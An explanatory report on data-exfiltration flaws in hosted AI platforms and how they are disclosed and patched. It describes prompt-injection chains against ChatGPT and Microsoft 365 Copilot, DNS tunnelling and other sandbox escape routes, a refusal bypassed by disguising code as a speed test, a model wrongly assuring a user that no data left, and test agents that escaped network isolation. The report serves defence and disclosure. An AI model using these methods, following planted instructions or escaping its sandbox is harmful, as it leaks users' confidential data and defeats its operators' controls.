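# Vulnerability disclosure and patching for hosted AI platforms

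## Hosted AI platforms, data-exfiltration flaws and coordinated disclosure

A hosted AI platform is an AI service that runs on the machines of its vendor or a cloud provider and that customers reach over the network. Examples include ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Amazon Bedrock. People use these services to read contracts, summarise mailboxes and analyse spreadsheets, so the platforms handle a great deal of confidential material. A data-exfiltration flaw lets some of that material reach someone not authorised to have it. When an outsider finds such a flaw, the usual process is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports it privately to the vendor, the vendor fixes it, and the finder publishes an account later, by agreement or when a deadline runs out.

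Researchers keep finding these flaws. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how a single pasted prompt could make ChatGPT send a user's messages and files to an outside server by hiding them in the lookups computers make to find internet addresses. On 5 December, Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported three similar ways to steal data through the assistant.

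### The parts of a platform and who controls them

The user of a hosted AI platform sees little more than a text box. The platform behind it has several parts, which different companies write and operate, and data can leak from any of them.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Takes in messages and files; displays answers with their links and images | The vendor |
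| Model | Produces the answers and the requests to tools | The vendor, or another developer that licenses the model to it |
| Tools | Search the web, open files, send email | The vendor for built-in tools, outside developers for add-ons |
| Code-execution sandbox | Runs code that the model or user has written, in isolation | The vendor |
| Connected accounts | Give the assistant access to mailboxes, calendars and document stores | The customer grants and withdraws access; the account's provider runs the service |
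| Cloud | Supplies servers, storage and network, and keeps tenants (the customers who share the platform) apart | The cloud provider, sometimes the vendor itself |
| Chips | Carry out the model's calculations | The chip maker writes the firmware and drivers; the operator of the machines installs them |

Vendors limit several of these parts at once. In ChatGPT, as Check Point Research describes it, the web-search tool is not allowed to send out chat content in the URLs it requests. The sandbox, a Linux environment for running Python, blocks direct outbound network traffic. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that other people have configured with their own instructions, files and connections, can legitimately send data to outside services through what OpenAI calls Actions. Before an Action sends anything, a dialog shows the user the destination and the data and asks for approval.

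Customers control very little of this. A company can disconnect a mailbox, narrow the permissions on a document store, or turn off a tool if the provider offers that setting. But it cannot read the sandbox's network rules, and it will not know which firmware the chips run unless the provider discloses it.

### Three conditions for a leak

Some leaks come from ordinary programming errors or chip faults, which attackers can exploit without misleading a model. The leaks peculiar to AI assistants require three conditions together: the model reads text that an outsider controls, it can access private data, and there is a way to send that data out. The software developer Willison (2025) listed these conditions in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* and warned that an attacker can easily steal data from any assistant that meets all three.

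The outsider's text matters because of prompt injection, in which text in a prompt, file, email or web page makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A language model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's request and any fetched document as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it writes its answer by predicting the next token. Nothing in that process ensures that only the vendor and the user can give the model instructions. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*: a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it for interview. The applicant can do this without an account on that system.

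A hypothetical example shows how these conditions combine. Suppose a packaging supplier emails a quotation to a purchasing manager whose AI assistant can read her mailbox and her company's shared documents. The quotation includes a paragraph in white type on a white background. She can't see it, but the software that extracts the text ignores colour, so when she asks for a summary of the week's quotations, the model receives the hidden paragraph along with the prices. The paragraph is written like a routine procurement note and contains instructions for the assistant to find the highest price the buyer has approved and put it in the web address of an image.

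The assistant searches the shared documents with the manager's own permissions and finds a budget memo that she is entitled to read. The assistant's summary includes an image, which the manager sees as a small logo. To display the image, the chat interface requests it from the supplier's server. The image's address contains the figure from the memo, so the request gives the supplier that figure.

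Removing any one condition prevents this theft. If the hidden paragraph never reaches the model, the model has no malicious instruction to follow. If the assistant can't access the shared documents, the model may follow the instruction but has no budget figure to send. If the interface doesn't load images from unknown servers, the summary may look odd, but the figure does not leave the platform.

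Vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the route through which data leaves. By June 2025, Willison had collected dozens of such cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Slack, Amazon Q and Anthropic's Claude app, and found that vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly this way. Ordinary code can enforce the block whatever the model does, but the model still obeys the hidden instructions, so the attack works again when somebody discovers another route. Willison thinks the possible routes are almost limitless, and several vendors appear on his list more than once.

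OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the problem similarly. An attacker needs a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The paper's example is a real email that researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, but midway through it asks the assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI says filters for malicious input do not usually catch such messages because doing so means detecting a lie without the context. The company therefore added a check at the sink, Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party and either asks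 the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. OpenAI also says most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but it gives no rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the protection comes from the model and how much from the check.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises customers to give an agent access only to the private data its task needs. It also recommends specific instructions, because a broad one, such as reviewing all email and taking whatever action is necessary, makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the agent.

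It is doubtful that anyone can remove the cause. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older flaw in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command, by passing the text separately so that the database never treats it as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models, which do not inherently distinguish data from instructions. OpenAI took a similar view in a December 2025 post, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). David C recommends limiting the damage instead, for example by denying a model its privileged tools while it processes email from strangers. When a vendor reports that it has fixed a leak of this kind, it has normally blocked one particular route by which data can escape.

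### Repair without installation

When a vendor fixes a flaw in installed software, it announces the corrected version with a version number, and each customer then has to install it, often after testing it. Attackers read the announcement too, so the days between publication and installation are dangerous.

Customers of a hosted platform don't have to install fixes themselves. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the vendor of a cloud service is also its deployer and can fix a problem in place. Microsoft patched CVE-2026-24301, a flaw that let Copilot leak sensitive data, "server-side", as TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August 2026. Once such a fix is fully in place, it protects every customer, including those who have no IT staff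 or never read security news.

But customers lose the ability to check a fix or postpone it. They have no version number to compare with an advisory, and they cannot easily test the fix because that would mean attacking the vendor's live service. They have no way to see whether the vendor blocked the published attack but missed a close variant. They also cannot postpone the change if it breaks a process they depend on.

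Customers of a hosted platform may also never learn that a flaw existed. A vendor of installed software has to announce a security update, or hardly anyone would install it. A hosted vendor has no such practical need, and CERT/CC notes that public disclosure is less common for flaws of this type. Even if the fix is complete, customers who don't hear about the flaw have no reason to ask whether their own documents were exfiltrated while it was open. OpenAI finished fixing the ChatGPT flaw on 20 February 2026, and Check Point Research published its account on 30 March.

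### The vocabulary of disclosure

Finders and vendors can choose how much to reveal about a flaw. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* defines full disclosure as the finder publishing everything, typically including working attack code and sometimes without first warning the vendor. Its supporters argue that it lets customers judge the danger and press the vendor to act, and lets other researchers confirm the finding. Limited disclosure withholds the attack code or other technical details to slow attackers while users protect themselves. In private disclosure, the vendor tells only its customers. Some flaws stay secret, occasionally because the finder has signed a non-disclosure agreement, and CERT/CC notes that data on the results of keeping flaws secret are hard to find.

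CERT/CC considers private disclosure often impractical for widely deployed software, whose vendor may not know who runs it. But the vendor of a hosted platform has account records for nearly all its customers and could notify them privately. There is also less reason to withhold technical details once the vendor has fixed the only running copy, although a competitor's product may have the same flaw.

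Coordinated disclosure concerns the process more than the amount published. The finder, the vendor and sometimes a neutral coordinator work out who needs to know what, and when. Many people still call this "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC avoids the phrase because vendors think it irresponsible to publish a flaw before a patch exists, while finders think it irresponsible for vendors to take too long to write one. According to TechTarget's *vulnerability disclosure*, many vendors also run bug bounties, which reward researchers for finding flaws.

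A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as the Copilot number above, is a public label for one vulnerability, so people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Numbering authorities assign the identifiers, and the authority that gets to decide first is often the product's vendor. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an authority should disclose and number a flaw that could cause significant harm, or that requires action or risk assessment by anyone besides the vendor and the authority. It may not base its decision solely on the product being a cloud or AI service.

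The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. In its current versions, 7.0 or more is high and 9.0 or more is critical. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), cautions that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". NVD staff score only a flaw's innate characteristics, not its effect on a particular organisation. When a vendor publishes a vulnerability without any details, they assume the worst and score it 10.0, so a very high score sometimes reflects how little the vendor disclosed more than the flaw itself.

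Two international standards cover the vendor's side of disclosure and patching, for services as well as products. According to ISO's (2018) summary of ISO/IEC 29147, vendors should receive reports of possible vulnerabilities and publish information about the remedy. Under its companion, ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO, 2019), they should investigate each report, triage it (decide whether it is valid, how severe it is and who must act) and repair the flaw. That standard also recommends that a vendor's internal policy include a target schedule for developing remedies. ISO has marked 29147 for revision and has a working draft of a new 30111.

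### Security flaws and model behaviour

These procedures depend on someone recognising that a flaw is a vulnerability. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 29147:2018* (2018), the British edition of the standard, defines a vulnerability as behaviour or conditions that violate "an implicit or explicit security policy". A missing check that lets one tenant open another tenant's files is a clear case, because the exploit works every time and a programmer can point to the faulty code.

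A jailbreak is a different kind of failure, in which the user prompts the model to produce something the vendor's content rules forbid, such as Willison's example of a recipe for napalm. The output may embarrass the vendor or do harm, but it doesn't give anyone access to another person's data. The main remedies are training the model and filtering its output.

The supplier's quotation has features of both. The mail system delivered a message, the search returned a document that the manager was allowed to read, and the chat interface displayed an image, so no permission check was missing. The model failed by following instructions from the wrong author, and it might not have done so on another attempt. Yet an outsider now has a confidential figure, which violates any sensible security policy and so meets the standard's definition.

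OpenAI runs two bounty programmes, and it is not always clear which one covers prompt injection. OpenAI (2026) directs reports of access beyond a user's permissions to its security programme. Its separate safety programme excludes jailbreaks but accepts third-party prompt injection that leaks a user's data, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. The threshold filters out flukes, but an attack's reliability is a poor measure of its harm. An attack that succeeds on one mailbox in five would not qualify, even though the attacker can send the same email to thousands of people at almost no cost. OpenAI may move reports between the programmes, and researchers do not always accept the category a vendor chooses.

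## Hidden outbound channels from code-execution sandboxes

When someone asks an AI assistant to chart a spreadsheet, the model writes a short program and the platform runs it in a code-execution sandbox. A prompt injection can shape that program, so the vendor has to treat the program as hostile. Many vendors cut the sandbox off from the internet, which usually means that a program inside can't open a direct connection to an outside server. The program may still need to look up domain names, install software libraries or reach a few approved services, and an attacker can misuse any of these.

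Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, lists several hidden outbound channels from recent security research: a name resolver left running in an otherwise offline environment, an empty list of permitted sites that lets everything through, a hostname that two components interpret differently, and a trusted package service that becomes a relay. Tuttle wrote the article for Vercel, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes for AI-written code, and it promotes Vercel's product, but outside researchers have found working examples of most of these channels. Data can leave through any of them even while the virtual machine or container correctly isolates the program from its host.

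### DNS lookups

Computers reach one another by numeric address, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names into those addresses. A program that needs an address sends the name to a resolver, a server that does lookups for many machines. If the resolver has no stored answer, it finds the name server responsible for that domain and sends it the query. Anyone who registers a domain can run its name server and log every query it receives.

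In DNS tunnelling, a program in the sandbox encodes a short piece of text, adds it to the front of the attacker's domain as if it were a hostname, and looks up the address. The sandbox contacts only its own resolver, but the resolver has no stored answer because nobody has looked up that name before, so it forwards the full name to the attacker's server. The query itself contains the text, so the server's reply doesn't matter.

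Check Point Research found this path open in ChatGPT, whose sandbox still allowed lookups. To show the consequences, the researchers built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results with the patient's name on it, described some symptoms and asked for an interpretation. The GPT provided one in a chat that looked ordinary, while the researchers' server received the patient's name and the medical assessment. OpenAI does not give builders of custom GPTs access to users' conversations, but the flaw let a dishonest builder obtain information from them.

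No approval dialog appeared. When the user asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere, the model confidently replied that it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location. According to Check Point Research, the model operated on the assumption that the sandbox could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as a transfer that needed the user's consent. The same assumption probably explains the denial. The model had no network log to check, so its answer is not evidence of whether data left the sandbox.

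The attacker's server also writes the reply to each lookup. Check Point Research used these replies to carry fragments of commands into the container, where a process reassembled and ran them and returned the results in further lookups. This gave the researchers a remote shell, which let them type commands into the Linux environment from outside. The commands never passed through the chat, so the model's safety checks did not apply and the user saw nothing. Check Point Research does not report reaching OpenAI's other machines or other users' containers this way.

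OpenAI told the researchers that it had already identified the underlying problem internally. Like ChatGPT, the code interpreter in Amazon Bedrock's AgentCore allowed outbound lookups.

#### How much a lookup can carry

DNS limits each part of a name, called a label, to 63 characters and the whole name to 253. Base64, a common way of writing arbitrary data as text, uses four characters for every three bytes, so a 60-character label carries 45 bytes. At one such label per lookup, a 500-byte medical summary, or about 80 words, needs 12 lookups, and a 1 MB file needs about 22,000.

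These numbers depend on the encoding. DNS treats capital and small letters as equivalent, and some resolvers randomize capitalization to make replies harder to forge, which would corrupt base64. Base32 avoids the problem but carries less data per character. One name can hold several labels, though, which raises the total.

| Data in each name | Bytes per lookup | Lookups for 500 bytes | Lookups for 1 MB |
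|---|---|---|---|
| One 60-character label, base64 | 45 | 12 | about 22,000 |
| One 60-character label, base32 | 37 | 14 | about 27,000 |
| Three 60-character labels, base64 | 135 | 4 | about 7,400 |

The figures leave out the few characters that an attacker would spend on numbering the pieces, and any repeats after lost packets.

A platform could raise an alarm when a sandbox makes more than 1,000 lookups in an hour. An attacker using single base64 labels would then have to trip the alarm or spread the theft of the 1 MB file over 22 hours, and a chat sandbox may not last that long. But sending the medical summary takes only about 1% of the hourly limit. If the operator lowers the threshold to a dozen, the alarm will go off whenever someone installs a few libraries. Counting bytes works even worse. A query with one full label takes up roughly 120 bytes on the network, so the whole summary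 adds about 1.5 KB, less than a small icon on a web page.

In older DNS thefts, the attacker had to take whole files or find the valuable part first, but now the model can select it. Check Point Research points out that a malicious prompt can ask for conclusions, such as a diagnosis or the gist of a contract. The important content of a long document may then fit in a handful of DNS lookups. Volume alarms still have some use against bulk theft, but any threshold an operator could tolerate will be too high to catch the most damaging sentence in a file.

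Alarms that examine the queried names detect these channels better, because long, random-looking labels under a domain that no other sandbox has queried are suspicious. But they need a few such queries before they can reliably identify a channel, and by then a short message has already been sent.

#### Refusing the lookup

The dependable defence is default-deny name resolution, in which the resolver answers queries for approved names and refuses all others. It has to refuse a query before forwarding it, because forwarding leaks the name even if the resolver then withholds the answer.

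Removing a cloud network's route to the internet does not stop DNS lookups of public names. In *DNS Exfiltration From an Air-Gapped VPC*, Mikhalev (2026) tested a private cloud network with no internet gateway or public address. A container inside the network and its host machine could still look up example.com, because such networks come with a resolver that handles any public name. The lookups stopped when a DNS firewall refused the name.

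Administrators can easily miss the setting that restricts DNS, even where the vendor provides it. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* documentation, a policy that permits certain IP addresses and names no domains leaves DNS unrestricted, even if every permitted address is on a private network. An administrator who allows only the address of the company's own database could reasonably believe that nothing can reach the internet, but the DNS channel is still open.

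Default-deny requires someone to maintain the list of allowed domains, and programs fail, often with a puzzling error, when a library's download site moves. A broad entry can also undo the protection if it covers a domain under which outsiders can set up their own name servers. Vercel's strictest mode blocks DNS altogether, which works for a program that charts an uploaded spreadsheet but not for an agent that has to fetch code from a repository.

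### Shared internal services

Closing the DNS channel doesn't cut sandboxes off from the services they use inside the platform. Python programs often need libraries, and a vendor can supply them from an internal package repository instead of giving sandboxes internet access. ChatGPT's sandboxes used a JFrog Artifactory installation for this, and containers belonging to different accounts all reached the same one.

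In September 2026, Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research reported that this repository connected accounts that OpenAI meant to keep apart. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) explains that any container could attach properties, short notes in a package's metadata, to an item in the repository, and any other container could read them. Two tenants who could not contact each other directly could therefore pass data through these notes.

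The researchers used the attacker's session to leave a task on the clipboard. When the victim's session next replied, it carried out the task with the victim's permissions and wrote back the result. In one test, ChatGPT fetched email data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session. Conversation history and files were also accessible. The victim saw a normal answer, and the only clue was a label beside it, which ChatGPT recorded after reading the mailbox. The data did not have to cross the platform's outer boundary to reach the attacker's session, so a monitor watching internet-bound traffic would not have detected the transfer.

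The Gmail theft that medianet describes took place in a test, though the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, could suggest that outsiders had read real people's mail. An attacker would first have to get the victim's session to read the note on the clipboard, for example through a pasted prompt or a malicious custom GPT. The Gmail theft also required the victim to have connected Gmail. These conditions make a mass attack less likely, but they don't excuse the design, because users have no reason to expect that a stranger's sandbox can exchange messages with theirs.

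After Check Point Research reported the flaw, OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the repository out of service. In a separate account to medianet, Check Point Research said the same repository was at the root of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and that it had demonstrated the flaw before the activity that led to the break-in. AI agents in OpenAI's restricted test environments had got around their network isolation and eventually broken into Hugging Face's systems. This gave OpenAI a pressing reason of its own to remove the repository, so it is unclear whether the report prompted the removal.

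ChatGPT had an earlier, milder problem of this type, confined to a single user's account. *ChatGPT*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, described how all the GPTs one person used shared a container, so a GPT from an unknown builder could read and overwrite files the person had given to another GPT. OpenAI addressed this in May 2024.

The simplest protection for a package repository is to make it read-only for sandboxes, which need to download libraries but not to annotate them. Some shared services do have to accept writes. For these, the vendor can issue separate credentials for each tenant, so that the service can identify the tenant behind each request and show each tenant only its own notes. The platform then has to create a credential for every sandbox, deliver it safely and cancel it when the sandbox shuts down, perhaps thousands of times an hour. Giving every tenant a separate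 copy of the service would isolate them further, but would use more storage and slow installations, since the copies could no longer share downloaded packages.

Even a read-only package repository can leak a little data. If it fetches missing packages from a public registry, it sends the name of each requested package outside, much as a DNS lookup sends a hostname. A vendor can prevent this by serving only pre-approved packages, but users will then complain about missing ones.

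### Flawed network filters

A sandbox with limited internet access relies on a filter to enforce its list of permitted sites. Vercel runs its filter on the host machine, outside the virtual machine that holds the customer's code, so a program with full control of the sandbox still can't switch it off. When the program opens an encrypted connection, it first sends the site's name unencrypted, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). The filter checks that name against the list and, if it matches, lets the encrypted traffic through without decrypting it.

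This is fast and keeps Vercel out of its customers' data, but the filter checks only the name that the program supplies. Vercel's documentation warns that this allows domain fronting, in which a program puts an approved name in the SNI and a different one in the request inside the encrypted connection. If the same delivery network serves both sites, it may forward the request to the second. Many providers reject such mismatches, but Vercel's filter does not prevent them by default. The company advises customers to approve narrow hostnames whose servers host nothing else.

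In October 2026 the security startup AIR published a less obvious bypass. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a scenario in which a program in the sandbox sends a specially made digital certificate to an approved server. While handling the certificate, that server sends the attacker's server a request carrying information from the sandbox, so the sandbox never contacts the attacker directly.

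Smalley does not say which feature of certificates AIR used, but a certificate can list web addresses where the recipient may fetch the issuer's certificate or check whether the issuer has revoked this one. A server that visits those addresses is sending requests to places chosen by an unknown sender. If AIR used this feature, the weakness lies partly in the approved server, whose operator could stop it from visiting them. Vercel does not control the many servers its customers approve, which would explain why Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, calls the leak very hard to patch.

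Hoffman said Vercel had asked for time because "it's unclear for them right now how it's going to be done". This is AIR's account of a private exchange, and Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out, and Hoffman thought the flaw had existed for a long time. AIR sells AI security, so its talk of agents "going rogue" also advertises its services. The technical point does not depend on agents going rogue, since an ordinary prompt injection could supply the same instructions.

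One defence is for the filter to decrypt the connection, inspect the request and open its own connection to the approved server. Vercel already does this for domains where a customer has set rules about the content of requests, and it can then overwrite a mismatched site name. Decryption would probably stop AIR's method too, because the sandbox's certificate would go no further than the filter. However, the filter then handles readable customer data, which makes it a more valuable target. Decryption also uses more computing power, and programs that trust only particular certificates will fail to connect until they are reconfigured.

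Filters also fail because of programming errors. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, an entry in a vulnerability database, records that Anthropic's sandbox software did not properly enforce its network limits if the policy listed no allowed domains. A user who wrote the strictest possible policy could therefore end up with no effective restriction. Anthropic released a patch. In Vercel's product, an empty policy blocks everything, which is safer if an administrator forgets to fill in the list.

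### Permitted destinations

A filter that checks hostnames can work as intended and still let data out, because an attacker can have an account on an allowed service. Suppose a sandbox is allowed to reach only the file store where a company keeps its reports. The attacker opens an account at the same store and includes that account's access key in the hidden instructions. The program in the sandbox then uses the key to upload a confidential report to the attacker's account. The upload goes to an allowed hostname and is properly encrypted, so the filter can't distinguish it from a legitimate one. A researcher used this method to move files out of Claude's sandbox and into his own Anthropic account.

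Any service that accepts uploads from the public, including code-hosting sites, is open to the same trick. Lasso Security examined an early version of NemoClaw, a sandboxed environment for the OpenClaw agent. NemoClaw lets only named programs connect to each permitted domain, and the default policy in that version allowed the standard Git tools to connect to GitHub. This stops an unknown program from contacting GitHub, but Git can still upload files to any account whose credentials it has.

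The operator therefore has to filter by destination account as well as by hostname. Some services give each customer's storage its own hostname, so the operator can allow one storage area instead of the whole service. Elsewhere, a cloud provider may offer a private endpoint, a connection within the provider's own network from one customer's environment to one service. The operator can often add a rule limiting which accounts the connection can reach. Private endpoints are usually billed by the hour, and not every outside service offers one. They also don't separate tenants by themselves, as shown by ChatGPT's package repository, which was already on an internal network.

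For other services, the filter can supply the credential. Vercel's filter decrypts the request at the boundary, inserts the customer's key and sends the request on over a new encrypted connection. If the program has added the attacker's key in the same place, the filter replaces it, so the upload goes to the customer's account. Because the real key never enters the sandbox, a malicious program can't steal it for later use.

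Vercel's documentation warns that a rule can apply to only some requests, such as those to a particular path, and that a request matching no rule still goes to the permitted site unchanged. An attacker's upload, including its key, could get through this way. To prevent this, the customer has to add a final rule that rejects all other requests.

Components that manage credentials also need scrutiny. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* reports a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, another product for isolating AI agents, that let an add-on kit send a developer's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker once the developer had approved the kit. Docker has fixed the flaw. Even a correctly inserted key can do damage if it carries broad rights, since a program allowed to publish pages from the customer's account can publish a secret there. Least privilege limits this risk. For example, a key that can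 only add files to one private folder is of little use to a thief who has no access to that folder.

Account filtering takes more upkeep than a list of hostnames. The operator needs to know how each service identifies accounts, and a change at the service can break the rule or weaken it without the operator noticing. Legitimate work across two accounts, such as sending a file to a client, needs an exception.

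Operators can reduce risk with less effort by controlling when the network is open. Tuttle recommends opening it while trusted code installs libraries and downloads data, then closing it before any generated code runs. The generated code then can't send the data anywhere, whatever accounts the attacker holds. This works for jobs with a clear beginning and end, but it doesn't suit an agent that needs another library halfway through. The operator also has to keep hostile text out of the set-up phase.

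### How a vendor tests that a sandbox is closed

A failed connection from inside the sandbox is weak evidence that data cannot leave. Check Point Research saw ChatGPT block direct connections, but data still left through DNS. In AIR's scenario, the sandbox's own traffic went only to an approved server.

A better test checks whether data from the sandbox arrives somewhere outside it. The tester places a unique string in a sandbox and runs code there with full privileges, trying to send the string out by every path the environment offers, including name lookups, internal services and permitted sites. The tester then searches for the string on a name server and a web server under the tester's control, in a second account on the permitted services, and in another tenant's sandbox. Searching the other tenant's sandbox would have had a good chance of exposing ChatGPT's shared clipboard, but only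 if the tester had tried the repository's metadata as a path.

The test also needs a control, because no traffic will be detected if the sandbox is closed or if the detector is faulty. Mikhalev's experiment had one, since the lookup succeeded before the DNS firewall blocked it. A vendor should repeat the test with an empty policy and with the filter disabled, to learn whether the sandbox fails open, and again whenever it adds a service or changes the network rules. Automated agents make it practical to repeat the test often. Vercel (2026) says its chief technology officer used an open-weight model without safeguards to test its sandbox. The model did not escape, but it mapped the system's kernel, built a virtual machine to reproduce its ideas and wrote a program to flood the software with malformed input.

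A vendor's own testers tend to try the paths they already know, which is a reason to pay outsiders. In August 2026 Vercel opened a two-week public challenge offering up to $50,000 per report and up to $1 million in total. Entrants could attack the virtual machine or the network filter, and Vercel counted reaching an unauthorised destination or exfiltrating data as a break even if the virtual machine wasn't compromised. It paid only for live demonstrations. That rule keeps out speculative reports but may also discourage people from reporting weaknesses they can't yet exploit.

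Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that the challenge's final tally included one critical finding, a flaw that the security firm pwn.ai found in the Linux kernel's networking code. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw exposed host memory in Vercel's live sandboxes, but that the researchers ran code on a host only in the laboratory. Yibelo's firm also reported a separate escape through the network. These serious faults were in a product that Yibelo considered better hardened than the industry norm.

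AIR published its certificate bypass about six weeks after the challenge closed. If Hoffman is right that the flaw was longstanding, it existed while researchers were competing for the million dollars, and either none of them reported it or Vercel had not managed to fix it.

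## Leaks through chat interfaces and connected accounts

Data can leave a hosted AI platform even when its sandbox is sealed. The chat interface and the mail and file tools run outside the sandbox, and they need network access for ordinary tasks such as displaying an image or opening a web page. Any request they send can carry data in its address, as the image request did in the packaging supplier's attack.

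An image is the most convenient way to leak data because it loads without a click. A link usually needs a click, although some services follow links automatically, for instance while processing a saved document. ChatGPT's HTML previews run web code from a chat as a small working page, so a stranger's code can run in the user's browser. When an assistant opens a web page itself, the request comes from the vendor's servers, so the customer's network monitoring can't detect it.

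Vendors restrict images and scripts with a content security policy (CSP), which tells the browser which sites a web page may load content from. Browsers enforce the policy strictly, but they check only the sites they contact directly. If an approved site will fetch any address it is given, an attacker can use it as a relay.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

#### EchoLeak

The security company Aim found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Aim published the details in June, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. In this "zero-click" attack, the victim only had to ask Copilot a work question while the attacker's email was in the mailbox.

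Copilot answers a user's question by first searching their mail, files and Teams chats and adding relevant passages to the model's prompt. For the attack to work, text from the attacker's email had to be among those passages. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that Aim wrote one long email that looked like a collection of guides to onboarding, HR questions, leave and other topics, with the same instructions under each heading. Aim assumed that Copilot's search splits long texts into pieces, and in its tests, questions on various topics retrieved the email.

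Microsoft had several defences. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, so Aim addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed links and images that pointed outside the organisation, but its filter missed an alternative notation for them. The CSP blocked images from unknown sites but allowed many Microsoft domains, and a Teams service on one of those domains would fetch any address it received. SharePoint could relay requests in a similar way, but the victim would first have had to accept an invitation. Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have exposed the email, so Aim included a request never to refer to the email, giving compliance as the reason.

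The instructions asked for the most sensitive information available, which could come from the chat history or from any email or file that Copilot had retrieved. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers, and explains every step of the attack but not what Microsoft changed.

#### SearchLeak

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack chain against Copilot that needed one click. The victim opened a link to Microsoft's own site in which the attacker had put instructions in place of a search query, and Copilot followed them. In the demonstration, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's title, which may contain a login code, into the address of an image.

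Microsoft neutralised such images only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displays an answer while it is still arriving, so by then the browser had already requested the image. The CSP allowed the request because it went to Bing, and Bing's search-by-image feature then fetched the attacker's address. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025.

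Microsoft patched SearchLeak. Varonis had earlier attacked the consumer version of Copilot by putting a prompt in a web address, and was surprised that the same trick still worked in the business version. According to TechRadar, Varonis published another Copilot leak in August, CoSnitch, which combined malicious web addresses with false entries in the assistant's memory.

#### ChatMate

Most of these attacks send out whatever the original instructions asked for, but ChatMate let the attacker keep sending new prompts. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes how Rubrik Zero Labs, the research arm of a data security firm, took live control of a victim's assistant. When the victim asked Copilot about a malicious document, hidden text in the document led Copilot to run code that broke out of the sandbox. The attacker could then type prompts into the victim's session,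 read the complete answers and decide what to ask next.

Rubrik first had to get Copilot to run code it would normally refuse. Copilot refused to list the sandbox's running processes, but it ran the same code when the researchers compressed it and presented the job as a decompression speed test. In rare cases Copilot unpacked the data without running it and refused after inspecting the contents. Once the code was running, Rubrik obtained full administrator rights inside the sandbox, escaped from the container to the host machine, and set up the channel to the victim's session.

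Rubrik found the Copilot flaw in February 2026 and Microsoft patched it by mid-March, according to *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Villamil, 2026). Joe Hladik, the head of Rubrik's team, estimated in an interview for the article that the escape could give an attacker control of hundreds or thousands of a tenant's files, or many more. The published demonstration shows only one victim's data being read, one prompt at a time.

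#### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, and in December 2026 the same research team presented three more zero-click attack chains against Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). Like EchoLeak, each began with an email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft's protections against prompt injection stopped none of them. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot did not obey blunt commands, but instructions that looked like legitimate requests could fool it.

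The chains differed in how the data left:

| Way out | How it worked | When the data left | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | The browser loaded an image through Bing, whose servers contacted the attacker's server | When the answer appeared | 15 November |
| Generated file | Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link, and Microsoft's background processing followed the link | One to eight minutes after the chat ended, in tests | 11 November |
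| Code interpreter | Code that Copilot ran contacted an outside server directly | While the code ran | 17 September |

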